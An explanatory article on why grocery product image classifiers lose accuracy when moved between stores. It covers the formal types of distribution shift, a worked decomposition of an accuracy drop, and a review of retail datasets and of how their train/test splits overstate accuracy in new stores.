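# Distribution shift between retail stores: why an image classifier trained on one store's products fails on another's

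## What changes when a classifier moves to another store

A retail product classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a grocery item and returns the item's name. Developers make one by collecting photographs, labelling each with the correct product, and training a neural network to predict those labels. Here, "product" means one stock keeping unit (SKU), a single sellable item of a particular size and flavour, so a 500 ml bottle and a 1.5-litre bottle of the same cola are two products.

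An image classifier tends to do best in its source stores, where its training photographs were taken. When a retailer uses it in a new store, called a target store, its accuracy often falls because the photographs are different, even though the program hasn't changed. Statisticians call any difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. Moving to another store causes several shifts at once, through differences in packaging, shelves, product range and cameras.

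### From shelf photograph to product name

Most systems identify products in two steps. First, an object detector, a network that locates objects in an image, draws a rectangle around each item on a photographed shelf. Software then cuts out each rectangle, and a second network identifies the product in the cut-out, or crop. In the simplest design, the second network is a fixed classifier, which computes a score for each product on a list that the developers chose before training and labels the crop with the highest-scoring product. The main alternative is catalogue matching, which identifies a product by finding the catalogue image most similar to the crop.

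Finding the products on a shelf is easier than naming them. In *A deep learning pipeline for product recognition on store shelves*, Tonioni, Serra and Di Stefano (2018) trained a detector on 1,247 shelf images labelled with bounding boxes but no product names. They took these images from videos they had shot with a tablet on a cart. The test photographs came from a different camera and showed different products in different stores, yet they report that the detector still performed well. In *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap*, three Walmart engineers, Zhang, Mazumder and Lomakin (2026), treat detection as largely solved and naming the product in each crop as the bottleneck. A detector only has to tell a pack from a gap or a price tag, and packs look similar across stores. Telling one flavour of cereal from another depends on small printed details, which are easier to lose.

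Retailers use these systems for shelf audits, which are checks of which products are where. *RP2K* (2020), which presents a large dataset of product photographs, describes software that compares a shelf with the planogram (the retailer's plan of which product goes where), spots misplaced items, and sends an alert when a shelf is empty but the warehouse still has stock. In June 2026 the Nebraska grocer B&R Stores put a shelf-scanning robot into some of its Lincoln shops to replace manual audits. The robot's maker says in a press release that manual audits take store staff up to 30 hours a week (*B&R Stores Introduces Simbe's Tally Inventory Robot in Stores*, Perishable News, 2026).

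At self-checkouts, loose apples and bread rolls often have no barcode, so the shopper must find them in a menu. A system on trial in three Rimi supermarkets in Vilnius identifies the most commonly bought loose fruit and vegetables with 97% accuracy, according to Lrytas' *Prekybos centruose bręsta didelė naujovė* (2026). Because the trial covers only one chain in one city, that figure is weak evidence of how accurate the system would be in a shop with different produce and lighting. After a test in five stores, the Czech chain Albert is adding similar recognition to its self-checkouts for both produce and bakery goods, as Brejlová reports in *Albert nasazuje umělou inteligenci na samoobslužné pokladny*.

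Visually impaired shoppers can use a classifier to identify products whose labels they can't read. Google's Android app Lookout speaks the brand and size of the product in front of the phone. This is useful because many foods come in the same boxes, tins and bottles and differ only in what the label shows, as Chen (2020) explains in *On-device Supermarket Product Recognition*. Klasson, Zhang and Kjellström (2019), in *A Hierarchical Grocery Store Image Dataset with Visual and Semantic Labels*, note that people who cannot see the pack have trouble finding the barcode on milk, juice and yogurt cartons, which limits how much barcode readers help.

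Which errors matter also depends on how the system is used. Tonioni and colleagues separate a customer task, where finding one example of each visible product is enough, from a management task, where the system must recognise every item on the shelf. In the management task, a product with forty packs on display therefore counts forty times as much as a product with one pack, whereas in the customer task they count equally. At a self-checkout, how much a product counts depends on how much of it people buy. Two systems in the same store can therefore handle quite different mixes of products.

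### What differs between two stores

Packaging is the most visible difference. Store A might sell a coffee in its ordinary jar while store B still stocks the Christmas edition. The coffee and the size are the same, so the classifier should give both jars the same label despite their different colours and artwork. Tonioni and colleagues cite seasonal packs as a reason why a practical system must cope with changes in a product's appearance. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (2026) describes new SKUs and redesigned packs as daily events, and therefore calls fixed classifiers "operationally unsustainable".

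Shelf arrangement changes what a crop contains. One shop lines up its yogurt pots with the labels forward, while another leaves them in cardboard trays that hide the lower third of each pot. Fruit is a harder case because shops pile it in open bins and put similar kinds side by side. Klasson and colleagues photographed produce and refrigerated goods in 18 stores and found items in the wrong place often enough to highlight the problem. One of their example images shows red and green apples mixed in one bin, where even a person might be unsure which apple the label refers to.

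Package size is hard to recognise because resizing an image can hide it. A convenience shop may stock the 500 ml cola and a hypermarket mostly the 1.5-litre bottle. Networks usually take their input at a fixed size (224 or 384 pixels in the models that Zhang and colleagues trained), and once software has scaled both crops to fit, a large bottle and a small one of the same shape look nearly alike. The printed volume still distinguishes them if the photograph is sharp enough to read. Lookout runs a text reader on each crop partly to recover the packet size and flavour.

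The product mix, meaning how often each product occurs, also changes. A shop beside a university might give half an aisle to instant noodles, and a village shop might stock butter from a local dairy that no other branch sells. According to Chen, the Lookout app deals with these differences by selecting its list of two million popular products based on the user's location. Google's help page *Use Lookout to explore your surroundings* has instructions for changing the country for food labels and downloading the matching data.

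Cameras and lighting differ between stores even when the products are the same. A robot might photograph a freezer door straight on from the middle of the aisle, while an employee with a phone stands closer, at an angle, and captures the reflection of a ceiling lamp in the glass. Zhang and colleagues list glare from glass displays among the common defects of in-store images, along with blur, low resolution and packages that block one another. Klasson and colleagues took all their photographs with a 16-megapixel Android phone, which removes most of the camera difference, but still found that photographs from the same store visit shared their lighting and background. A network can learn to rely on that background, which will be different in another store.

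### The formal types of shift

Write x for a crop and y for the product in it. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that a crop taken at random in a store looks like x and shows product y. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift as any difference in this joint distribution between the domain that supplies the training data and the domain where the model is at work. With stores as the domains, there is a shift whenever P_A(x, y) ≠ P_B(x, y). The joint distribution factors in two ways:

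P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Here P(y) is how often each product occurs, and P(x | y) is how a product's appearance varies across photographs. P(x) is how crops vary overall, and P(y | x) gives the right product for a given crop. The standard types of shift differ in which factor stays the same.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a cat and dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. The grocery equivalent is a move to a dimmer store, where dark crops become common but a dark crop of an oat milk carton still shows oat milk. The classifier can still fail because it learned only an approximation of P(y | x), which is good where training crops were plentiful and may be poor elsewhere.

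Under label shift, the share of each product, P(y), changes, but the way each product looks, P(x | y), does not. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. In a store, label shift could mean that store B stocks more decaffeinated coffee than store A, but the jars look the same. A fixed classifier's accuracy on a product is an average over that product's looks, so its accuracy on each product stays exactly the same, and its overall accuracy changes only because the products' shares change. Methods that correct for label shift rely on the classifier behaving the same way on each product.

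Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, so that P(y | x) itself changes. The textbook's example is the regional names for soft drinks in the United States. Concept shift could also occur between two grocery chains if one gives a six-pack its own product code and the other files it under the code for a single can. The same photograph would then have a different correct label at each chain, and better photographs would not fix the problem. According to the textbook, in the extreme case developers can hardly do better than collect new labels and train again.

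*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) covers a case that the definitions above leave out, that of a product like the village butter, which store A never sold. In this setting, the shares of the familiar classes may change, each familiar class still looks the same, and the target data may contain a class that is absent from the source data. In a shop, that class is an unknown product, meaning one that the target store sells but the classifier has no label for. A fixed classifier gets every crop of an unknown product wrong because it always gives the highest score to a product it already has a label for.

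Differences between stores are easier to describe with two plainer terms. An appearance shift is a change in P(x | y), when the same product looks different in photographs. A product-mix shift is a change in P(y), how often each product appears. Strict label shift is a product-mix shift with no appearance shift, which is unlikely between two real stores.

### Why one move mixes the types

When a chain moves a classifier from a city-centre convenience shop to an out-of-town hypermarket, the larger building causes four kinds of shift. The aisles are wider, so the camera is further back and each crop has fewer pixels. The product range is several times larger and includes products the classifier was not trained on. Family packs replace single portions, and some goods come in multipacks with their own codes.

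The formal types of shift can also overlap. Suppose, as an invented example, that front-on crops of a cola bottle give no clue to its size, and that 80% of those crops show the 500 ml bottle in store A but only 30% do in store B. A classifier trained in store A that always answers "500 ml" is right 80% of the time there and 30% of the time in store B. Each size of bottle looks the same in both stores, so this is label shift. It is not covariate shift, because the probability that such a crop shows the 500 ml bottle, P(y | x), has changed. If the volume were legible in every crop, the image alone would determine the label, and the same change of stock would satisfy both definitions. Dive into Deep Learning notes this overlap for deterministic labels. Whether a change of stock fits one definition or both can therefore depend on camera resolution.

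One response is to assume less. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, reports that critics have found covariate shift alone and label shift alone insufficient for common adaptation tasks, and studies a combination, factorizable joint shift. It requires that the ratio of target to source probability split into a part that depends only on the image and a part that depends only on the label:

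P_B(x, y) / P_A(x, y) = h(x) · g(y)

In a shop, g would raise the weight of products that store B stocks more heavily, and h would raise the weight of the kinds of picture that its cameras produce more often. Tasche shows that every shift of this form amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. This is closer to a real move between stores, but unlabelled photographs from store B do not by themselves determine h and g uniquely. The ratio also makes sense only if everything that can occur in store B had some chance of occurring in store A, which Tasche calls "a rather strong assumption". The village butter violates this assumption, as does a redesigned pack that appears in no source photograph.

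Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, put the new classes into the formula. They write the target data as a mixture:

P_B(x, y) = (1 − α) · P_B,known(x, y) + α · P_B,new(x)

α is the share of crops that show unknown products, and the distribution of the known products may also differ from the one in training. The paper argues that a new class is unlikely to be the only change, which fits groceries well. It also proves that conditions sufficient to identify a new class under label shift are no longer sufficient once the known classes may change in more general ways, and that in the worst case no algorithm can guarantee better than chance.

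In a cereal aisle, for example, a familiar cereal in a new box and a cereal the chain has never sold before both produce crops unlike anything in the training set, and the crop alone may not show which is which. Chaudhari and colleagues make the problem solvable by assuming that known classes in the target still resemble something in the source data, and that new classes are separable from them. Their experiments use everyday images, scene photographs and Amazon reviews, so it is unclear how often shelf photographs meet these assumptions, though redesigned packs clearly violate the first.

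### Splitting a fall in accuracy between two stores

To see the size of each effect, suppose a classifier has labels for three products. Its overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on all products, weighted by each product's share of the crops.

| Product | Share in store A | Accuracy in store A | Share in store B | Accuracy in store B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole milk | 70% | 98% | 30% | 90% |
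| Oat drink | 20% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Soy drink | 10% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Unknown products | 0% | – | 20% | 0% |

In store A, the classifier scores 0.70 × 98 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.10 × 80 = 94.6%. If only the stock changed and every carton looked as it did in store A, the classifier would score 0.30 × 98 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.20 × 80 = 72.4% in store B, with the unknown products adding nothing. If the appearance changed too, with new packs, dimmer lamps and a worse camera, the score would fall to 0.30 × 90 + 0.30 × 75 + 0.20 × 60 = 61.5%. Of the total fall of 33.1 points, 22.2 come from the product mix and the unknown products, and 10.9 come from appearance.

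The unknown products account for most of the 22.2-point drop. Among the three familiar drinks, store B's shares are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, and with store A's accuracies that mix would score 90.5%. The move from easy milk to harder soy therefore lowers accuracy by 4.1 points. The other 18.1 points are lost because a fifth of the crops show products the classifier has no label for. A test in store B that left out those crops would give an accuracy of 61.5 / 0.80, or about 76.9%, and would miss the largest cause of error in the store.

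How the loss splits between appearance and stock depends on which change is made first. If appearance changes first and the stock stays as it was in store A, the score is 0.70 × 90 + 0.20 × 75 + 0.10 × 60 = 84.0%, a loss of 10.6 points. Changing the stock then lowers the score to 61.5%, a loss of 22.5 points. The total is still 33.1 points, but 0.3 points have moved from appearance to stock because the two changes interact. Accuracy fell most on oat and soy, the drinks that became more common in store B, and this slightly outweighs the benefit of having less milk, on which accuracy also fell. Neither order is the correct one. The 0.3-point difference is small enough to ignore here, but it grows when the products that gain the most share are also the ones whose appearance changes most.

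*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces such splits to the Oaxaca-Blinder method, which economists introduced in 1973 to divide a disparity into a part from differing characteristics and a part from differing outcomes given those characteristics. For machine learning, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a loss of performance between a change in P(x) and a change in P(y | x), and makes the comparison on a range of inputs that occurs in both places. This is useful when a model trained on data from West Virginia is used in Maryland, where the same inputs may lead to different outcomes. It is less useful for product images. A legible milk carton is the same product in any store, so P(y | x) barely changes, and nearly all of the loss would be attributed to P(x), which combines changes in stock with changes in appearance,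 whereas splitting the loss by product separates them.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) addresses the order problem with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders. In the invented example, that gives 22.35 points to stock and 10.75 to appearance. The paper also shows that the same fall can call for different attributions, depending on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label, and that the data alone cannot in general settle the direction. In a shop the direction is clear enough, because somebody puts the product on the shelf before it is photographed. This is a reason to work with P(y) and P(x | y).

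The last column of the table takes the most work to fill in for a real store. It requires labelled photographs of each product from a held-out store, meaning one with no photographs in the training set, and enough photographs per product to make a figure like 75% reliable.

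## Training on studio photographs and testing on store shelves, 2007 to 2015

Researchers first studied this problem as a mismatch between studio and store photographs. Online shops already had clean studio pictures of most groceries, called packshots, and training on those would avoid the need to take photographs in stores. In *Recognizing Groceries in situ Using in vitro Training Data* (2007), Merler, Galleguillos and Belongie called the studio pictures "in vitro" and the store pictures "in situ". They wanted a portable device that would help blind people find the items on a shopping list, and argued that photographing shelves every time it needed training would be impractical.

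### GroZi-120

Their dataset, GroZi-120, covers 120 products. They started from about 4,000 barcodes supplied by a campus convenience store, ran a script that searched the web for pictures of each product, and removed duplicates and wrong products by hand. This gave them 676 web images, between 2 and 14 per product, with the backgrounds masked out. They then shot 29 camcorder videos in the same store in one day, about half an hour of footage in total. Cutting the products out of every fifth frame produced 11,194 store images. This count overstates the variety of the images, because neighbouring ones often show the same pack on the same shelf a sixth of a second apart.

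The researchers tried three standard matching methods. Colour matching counts how much of each colour the store image contains, and compares this count, called a histogram, with the average for the product's web images. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) finds distinctive points, such as the corners of printed letters, describes the pattern around each one in a way that survives resizing and rotation, and counts the points that two pictures share. The third method trains a detector for each product on simple patterns of light and dark, known as Haar-like features. It needs many examples, so the researchers distorted the perspective of the few web images until they had 200 per product.

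On crops of single products, SIFT did best, followed by colour matching and then the Haar-like features. Merler and colleagues reported these results as curves, with no single accuracy figure. The comparison probably favours SIFT, because for each product they tested on the ten store images with the most SIFT points. The methods also suited different products. SIFT did well on a mostly white box with clear lettering, where colour was little help, and colour matching did well on a yellow, orange and green pack with few sharp details.

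Finding a product in a whole video frame was much harder. SIFT placed its box on the right product 22% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 62%. The published averages for the other two methods are identical in every column, which is probably a misprint. The methods ranked differently in another version of the work, a technical report of the same title from January 2007, in which Merler and colleagues searched for only ten of the products. Colour matching had the highest hit rate for seven of them, and SIFT did not have the highest for any. Colour matching found one bright orange product in all 20 of its test frames. Finding a product this way depends on the colours of the neighbouring products, which vary from store to store.

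*Toward Real-Time Grocery Detection for the Visually Impaired* (Winlock, Christiansen and Belongie, 2010) gave a reason why the mismatch would persist: packaging changes regularly, so training images would need constant updating to match the shelves. Its system, ShelfScanner, searched GroZi-120 videos for the items on random ten-item shopping lists. At a strict setting, a shopper could expect to find about four of the ten items and to check around 1,000 wrong items.

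Of the 52 products in the videos, ShelfScanner could find 17 with no false alarms and 8 with up to 100 each, while the other 27 each took more than 100. Winlock and colleagues compared examples of easy and hard products and judged that the most important difference was whether the pack pictured on the web had the same design as the one in the store. They based this on looking at the pictures and did not test it separately from pose and lighting. Still, an outdated product photo would cause the same problem in any store that has switched to the new pack.

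### The Grocery Products dataset

GroZi-120 has far fewer products than a supermarket. In 2014, George and Floerkemeier published the Grocery Products dataset in *Recognizing Products*. It has 8,350 products in 80 categories, with a single packshot of each product. Its test set has 680 smartphone photographs of shelves in different grocery stores, and each photograph shows 6 to 30 products. George and Floerkemeier ran their experiments on the 3,235 products in the food section.

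Their system first narrows down the category by dividing a shelf photograph into patches, classifying each patch and counting the votes. It then compares the photograph with the packshots in the leading categories, pixel by pixel. Finally, it searches for a set of packshots that match well, cover most of the photograph and are likely to stand together on a shelf. Without this last step, the system could return several similar cereal boxes for a single box in the photograph.

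The system reached a mean average precision of 23.49%. Precision here is the share of products the system named that were in the photograph, and George and Floerkemeier averaged it over all photographs and over candidate lists of 5 to 70 products. Pixel matching alone scored 13.53%. Fisher vectors, then a leading way to summarise images for retrieval, scored at most 12.3%. George and Floerkemeier attribute this low score partly to building the summaries from studio images, which differed so much from the test photographs. When they supplied the correct category, precision rose to 42.56%, so choosing the wrong category caused many of the errors, but telling similar products apart remained difficult. On 885 frames from the GroZi-120 videos, which are blurrier, the system scored 13.21%.

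Adding a colour histogram made the results worse, because the lighting in stores is so different from studio lighting. Even the 23.49% may slightly overstate how well the system would do in a new store, because the training images for its "background" class (shelves and price tags) came from the test photographs.

### One system for many stores

In *Fine-Grained Product Class Recognition for Assisted Shopping*, George, Mircic and colleagues (2015) had a more ambitious goal: a system that would ideally be "trained once and used in multiple stores and scenarios", with little or no retraining when products are added or packs change. Their task was easier in one respect, because their system names a class of product, such as coffee or rice, and not the exact product. They trained it on the same 3,235 web images, sorted into 26 classes, and tested it on the 680 shelf photographs, treating each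 photograph as showing one class. Its accuracy is not comparable with the 23.49% above, because it can classify a shelf of coffee correctly without telling any two coffees apart.

It recognises classes through discriminative patches, which are image regions that occur often in one class and rarely elsewhere. The algorithm for finding them comes from Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, who developed it for photographs in general. It works as follows:

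1. Split the images into two halves and cut random patches of several sizes from the first half. Describe each patch by the directions of the edges in it.
2. Group patches with similar descriptions, and drop any group with fewer than three members.
3. For each group, train a detector to separate its patches from those in other images. The detector is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two sets of examples. For groceries, the other images are random packshots from the other 25 classes.
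4. Run each detector on the second half of the images. Its five best matches there become the new group. Drop the detector if it finds fewer than two matches.
5. Swap the halves and repeat until the groups stop changing, usually after four or five rounds.

The swap is needed because an SVM can memorise the patches it was trained on. If the algorithm searched those same images again, the groups would hardly change. It then ranks the surviving detectors by a score:

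score = purity + λ · discriminativeness

Purity is the sum of the detector's confidence scores on its best matches. Discriminativeness is the number of matches in the class's own images divided by the number in all images, and λ sets its weight. In an invented example, a detector for a picture of a coffee cup might find 90 matches on coffee packs and 10 elsewhere, giving a discriminativeness of 0.9. A detector for the logo of a brand that also sells tea and biscuits might find 30 on coffee packs and 70 elsewhere, giving 0.3, and would rank much lower.

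George and colleagues kept the best 210 detectors for each class, or 5,460 in total. For each shelf photograph, the system records only the highest detector score for each class, which gives 26 numbers. It does the same for each quarter of the photograph, bringing the total to 130 numbers, and a final set of SVMs uses these to choose the class.

They expected patches to help with several differences between studio and store. The algorithm tends to discard a logo shared by several classes, because the logo also appears in the images used as counterexamples. If a cardboard tray hides half a pack, patches on the other half can still match. Patches might also survive a redesign if the new artwork keeps the motif they show, which is often one that many products in a class share, such as the bowl on packets of rice. This is plausible, but they did not test the system on the same products before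 and after a redesign. The advantage is also limited to recognizing classes, because a bowl that appears on most packets of rice doesn't help distinguish one brand from another.

| Method | Average accuracy over 26 classes |
|---|---|
| Keypoint descriptors sorted into 200 types, with SVM | 12.4% |
| Patches on the whole photograph, with SVM | 41.8% |
| Patches on the whole photograph, highest score decides | 46.6% |
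| Patches on the whole photograph and its quarters, highest score decides | 49.9% |
| Patches on the whole photograph and its quarters, with SVM | 61.9% |

Random guessing would score about 4%. The baseline in the first row is simple, so the gap of almost 50 points is weaker evidence about patches than the differences among the other rows. Adding the quarters raised the SVM version's accuracy by 20 points.

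The system did best on classes with distinctive packaging, such as coffee, pasta and tea. It labelled 75% of the iced tea photographs as soft drinks, because the bottles look alike and often come from the same manufacturer, and it mostly confused milk with yogurt. Crisp packets were difficult because the foil crumples and reflects light. The full method was slow, taking 106.9 seconds per photograph on a single processor thread, although one requirement was an answer within seconds.

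### Text, thresholds and users' photographs

The system also read text, but only to interpret the shopping list, not to recognise shelves. It located and read the words printed on the packshots and counted how often each word appeared in each class. A user could then type a brand or product name and get its class, or a list of about four classes if the word was ambiguous. Winlock and colleagues had suggested reading text to depend less on pack design, since a new design often keeps the product's name.

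To avoid false announcements, the app told the user about a product only when the classification score passed a threshold. Precision stayed above 90% for recall of up to 50%, so the app could correctly announce half of the shelves with fewer than one in ten announcements wrong. These figures pool all the test photographs, and the same threshold could give a different error rate in a darker store.

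The third addition was active learning, in which the system selects the users' photographs that it classifies with the least confidence, a person labels them, and the classifier is retrained with them included. To test this, George and colleagues used some of the 680 shelf photographs for learning and the rest for testing. With 500 test photographs, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 64.4% after 140 labelled photographs and then levelled off. With 400 test photographs, it peaked at 65.5% after about 160 labelled photographs. With 180 test photographs, it started at 56.0% and reached 64.0% after 450 labelled photographs.

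These gains for real shelf photographs are modest and may overstate the benefit in a new store. George and colleagues do not say that they kept the stores separate when they divided the photographs into training and test sets. If they split the photographs at random, pictures of the same shelf could have been used for both training and testing.

### Later scores on GroZi-120

Researchers later tested deep neural networks on GroZi-120, most of them pretrained on large collections of general photographs and then trained further on the packshots. *Bag of Tricks for Retail Product Image Classification* (Srivastava, 2020) added a layer that averages image features over rectangles of many sizes, so that the network would use parts of a pack as well as its overall look. *Deterministic dropout for deep neural networks using composite random forest* (Santra, Paul and Mukherjee, 2020) switched off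 unimportant connections during training. *Retail Product Classification on Distinct Distribution of Training and Evaluation Data* (Jonathan and Kusuma, 2022) tested several older networks on greyscale images and also reported the result of Santra and colleagues.

| Work | Method | Accuracy on GroZi-120 |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava | Keypoint matching with a neural network | 44.8% |
| Santra and colleagues | AlexNet with selective dropout | 45.15% |
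| Srivastava | ResNeXt, first trained on the ImageNet collection | 58.66% |
| Srivastava | ResNeXt, first trained on Instagram images, then ImageNet | 60.4% |
| Jonathan and Kusuma | VGG-16 | 66.9% |
| Srivastava | Instagram-trained ResNeXt with the new layer | 70.8% |
| Srivastava | The same, with a penalty for overconfidence | 72.3% |

Small differences between the scores in this table mean little. The usual test uses ten store crops of each product, 1,200 in total, but Jonathan and Kusuma point out that earlier researchers did not publish which crops they had used. Jonathan and Kusuma chose theirs at random, whereas Merler and colleagues had taken the sharpest. Even with random selection, the margin of error is nearly three points either way. Jonathan and Kusuma also used other crops from the same store videos as a validation set, so their experiment did not rely on studio images alone.

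Srivastava's other tests give a rough idea of how much the type of training photograph matters. The ImageNet-trained ResNeXt that scored 58.66% on GroZi-120 scored 83.9% on CAPG-GP, a dataset of 102 products with one training image each, all good photographs of the actual products rather than packshots. It scored 99.3% on a third dataset, which has 10 products and 60 to 70 training images of each, apparently taken on real shelves. CAPG-GP has nearly as many products as GroZi-120 and fewer training images per product, so neither number explains the 25-point difference between them. GroZi-120's packshots may explain it, but so may the blurry 2007 camcorder footage in its test set.

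Since then, researchers have tried to close the gap by using generative networks to make studio photographs look like store photographs, and by catalogue matching. The title of *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (2026) suggests that the problem is still active. General vision-language models can now match grocery photographs to a text catalogue without special training. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the right product is among their top five answers 94.5% of the time, and that accuracy drops 17.5% when only the first answer counts.

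### Why a studio-to-shelf test cannot measure a move between stores

These experiments showed that a system can do well on clean product images and badly on real shelves, and that better methods recover part of the lost accuracy. A retailer moving a classifier from store A to store B has a different problem, because the classifier was usually trained on shelf photographs that already include glare, price tags and half-hidden packs.

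Suppose a classifier trained on packshots scores 60% in both stores, and one trained on store A's shelves scores 95% in store A and 80% in store B. The packshot classifier has a large studio-to-shelf gap but loses no accuracy between stores. The shelf-trained classifier is still the better choice for store B, even after losing 15 points. The packshot classifier's 60% score would not have predicted that loss or which classifier would do better in store B.

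Researchers cannot use GroZi-120 to compare stores because all its store images come from one store on one day. Its usual test has ten crops of every product, and the classifier has a label for each product. The test therefore also leaves out changes in the product mix and products without a label, both of which occur when a classifier is moved to a new store.

The Grocery Products photographs come from several stores, but the papers that introduced and used them give only results combined across stores. The 2015 system's combined accuracy of about 62% would be the same if it had scored 80% in one supermarket and 44% in another, with equal numbers of photographs from each.

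## Testing on stores left out of training, 2016 to 2022

From 2016 onwards, researchers published large sets of photographs from many ordinary stores, so they could train a classifier on some stores and test it on others. But several well-known datasets came already split into training and test sets without regard to store, so classifiers' scores on them are probably higher than a retailer could expect in a new store.

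### Why a random split overstates accuracy

Suppose an employee takes ten photographs of a yogurt shelf within a minute. All ten show the same pots under the same lamp, next to the same price tags, and one pot has a dented lid. A random split that assigns 80% of the images to training will put about eight of these photographs in the training set and two in the test set. The classifier can then identify the dented pot in the test photographs by its dent, which won't help it identify the same product in another store.

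In the extreme case, a test image has an exact copy in the training set. Leis and Ma (2026), in *Scoring, Not Learning*, counted such copies in a collection of cheese photographs from web searches. When they split the files at random, 60.5% of the test images had a pixel-identical copy in the training set. Their network classified 43.8% of these correctly, compared with 28.7% of the rest. Its accuracy on the whole test set was therefore about 38%, nine points higher than on the images without a copy. Some of the difference may arise because pictures that many websites copy could be clearer than average.

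Leis and Ma removed the copies by grouping matching images and putting each group on one side of the split. That would not be enough for store photographs. Two pictures of one yogurt pot from slightly different angles have different pixels, so software that looks for copies can miss them. Grouping photographs by where and when someone took them is safer. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) describes such a rule for videos of road traffic, in which any two frames within five seconds of each other go into the same subset. Applied strictly, this keeps an unbroken recording together, because each frame is within five seconds of the next. The equivalent group in a shop is all the photographs from one visit, but predicting accuracy in other stores requires grouping by whole store.

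Results can look reassuring when a dataset is split without grouping the images by store. For an early multi-store dataset, *The Freiburg Groceries Dataset*, Jund, Abdo and colleagues (2016) photographed groceries with four phones in various stores, flats and offices in Freiburg. They sorted 4,947 images into 25 broad classes, such as pasta and coffee, and divided them into five equal parts with the same mix of classes in each. They trained a network on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set. The mean accuracy was 78.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points across the five tests.

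The five tests agree because they are five samples of the same photographs, so they do not show how well the network would do in a new place. Jund and colleagues balanced the five parts by class and mention no rule about stores, so each part was probably a similar mixture of the same places. With about 990 images in each test, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in accuracy.

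The network's errors suggest that its accuracy could vary a good deal between stores. It often mistook plain white packs for flour, and cereal boxes with pictures of fruit for juice. It recognised water, jam and juice 88% to 93% of the time, but flour only 60%. Its accuracy would probably be below average in a discount store with shelves of plain white own-brand packs.

### Splits that keep some photographs together

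Klasson and colleagues split their 2019 dataset more carefully. It has 5,125 photographs from 18 stores in 81 classes, and for each class, they put all the photographs from one store in either the training set or the test set. The Golden Delicious apples in the test set, for example, came from different stores than those in the training set. The split gave 2,640 training and 2,485 test photographs. Their best benchmark accuracy was about 85%, with DenseNet-169, a pretrained network that they trained further on the grocery photographs.

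This rule prevents the dented-lid problem, but a store can still appear in both the training and test sets through different classes. For example, its Golden Delicious might be in the training set and its Granny Smiths in the test set. The classifier would then have been trained on images showing that store's lighting and bins, which could help it distinguish colours there. This could also reduce its accuracy if it had learned to associate those bins with Golden Delicious. The 85% is therefore a much better estimate of accuracy in a new store than a random split would give, but it may still be slightly too high or too low.

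Later users can easily lose this protection. *Real-time Food Recipe Generation with Mobile Deep Learning and Large Language Model* (2026) merges the dataset's fine classes into general ones such as "apple", adds images from Google and a fruit dataset, and splits the total of about 42,000 images 70:15:15 into training, validation and test sets. After images are pooled like this, the training and test stores stay separate only if users keep the store labels and split by store again.

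*Precise Detection in Densely Packed Scenes* (Goldman, Herzig and colleagues, 2019) introduced SKU-110K, a product detection dataset of 11,762 shelf photographs from thousands of supermarkets in the United States, Europe and East Asia. The dataset is split at random, but according to Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue of datasets, the same shelf display from the same shop never appears in more than one subset. This prevents the closest repeats between training and test, but a shop's cereal aisle can still be in the training set and its coffee aisle, lit by the same lamps, in the test set.

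For *Rethinking Object Detection in Retail Stores*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2020) photographed goods in 28 stores and apartments. They took the 34,022 training images in different locations from the 16,372 test images, to make it harder for a system to adapt to particular scenes. Of the datasets described so far, this one has the split closest to a move between stores. However, its task is to find and count goods in 140 broad categories, such as jackets and cakes, rather than to tell products apart. Cai and colleagues also write that the two sets of locations "share similar conditions and attributes", so the test may be easier than many real moves. They did not repeat the test with a random split, which would have shown how much separating the locations matters.

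### A 95% score from 500 stores

The dataset in *RP2K* is much closer to a shelf audit. Its collectors photographed shelves with smartphones in 500 stores in 10 cities, and annotators cut the 10,385 shelf photographs into 384,311 crops of 2,388 products. ResNet-34, a fairly small standard network, classified 95.18% of the test crops correctly. The creators recorded a store ID for each shelf photograph, but they describe the split between training and test data only as 0.9 to 0.1, without mentioning stores.

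The training and test sets probably overlap heavily. Each store has about 21 shelf photographs, with about 37 crops per photograph, so if the split ignored stores, practically every test crop comes from a store that also supplied training crops. If the creators split individual crops, even crops from the same photograph can be in both sets. When a test crop's photograph contains two other packs of the same product, each has a 90% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%.

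The 95% is therefore a good estimate of accuracy on more photographs taken in the same 500 stores at about the same time, but it is probably too high for a new store. The drop in accuracy at a new store might be small, because with so many stores in the training data, few lamps or shelf layouts would be entirely new. Since the store IDs were recorded, the drop could be measured by holding out 50 whole stores and retraining.

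The overlap may explain an odd result in *RP2K*, where data augmentation lowered accuracy from 95.18% to 90.41%. Developers often use this technique, which distorts training images at random, so that the network learns to tolerate variation. In this case it changed the perspective, borders and brightness. The paper suggests that the photographs already varied so much that further distortion did not make them more realistic. Another possible reason is that when test crops closely resemble training crops, a network gains by learning their exact appearance, and augmentation interferes with that. If so, a developer who relied on this test would reject a technique that might have helped in a new store.

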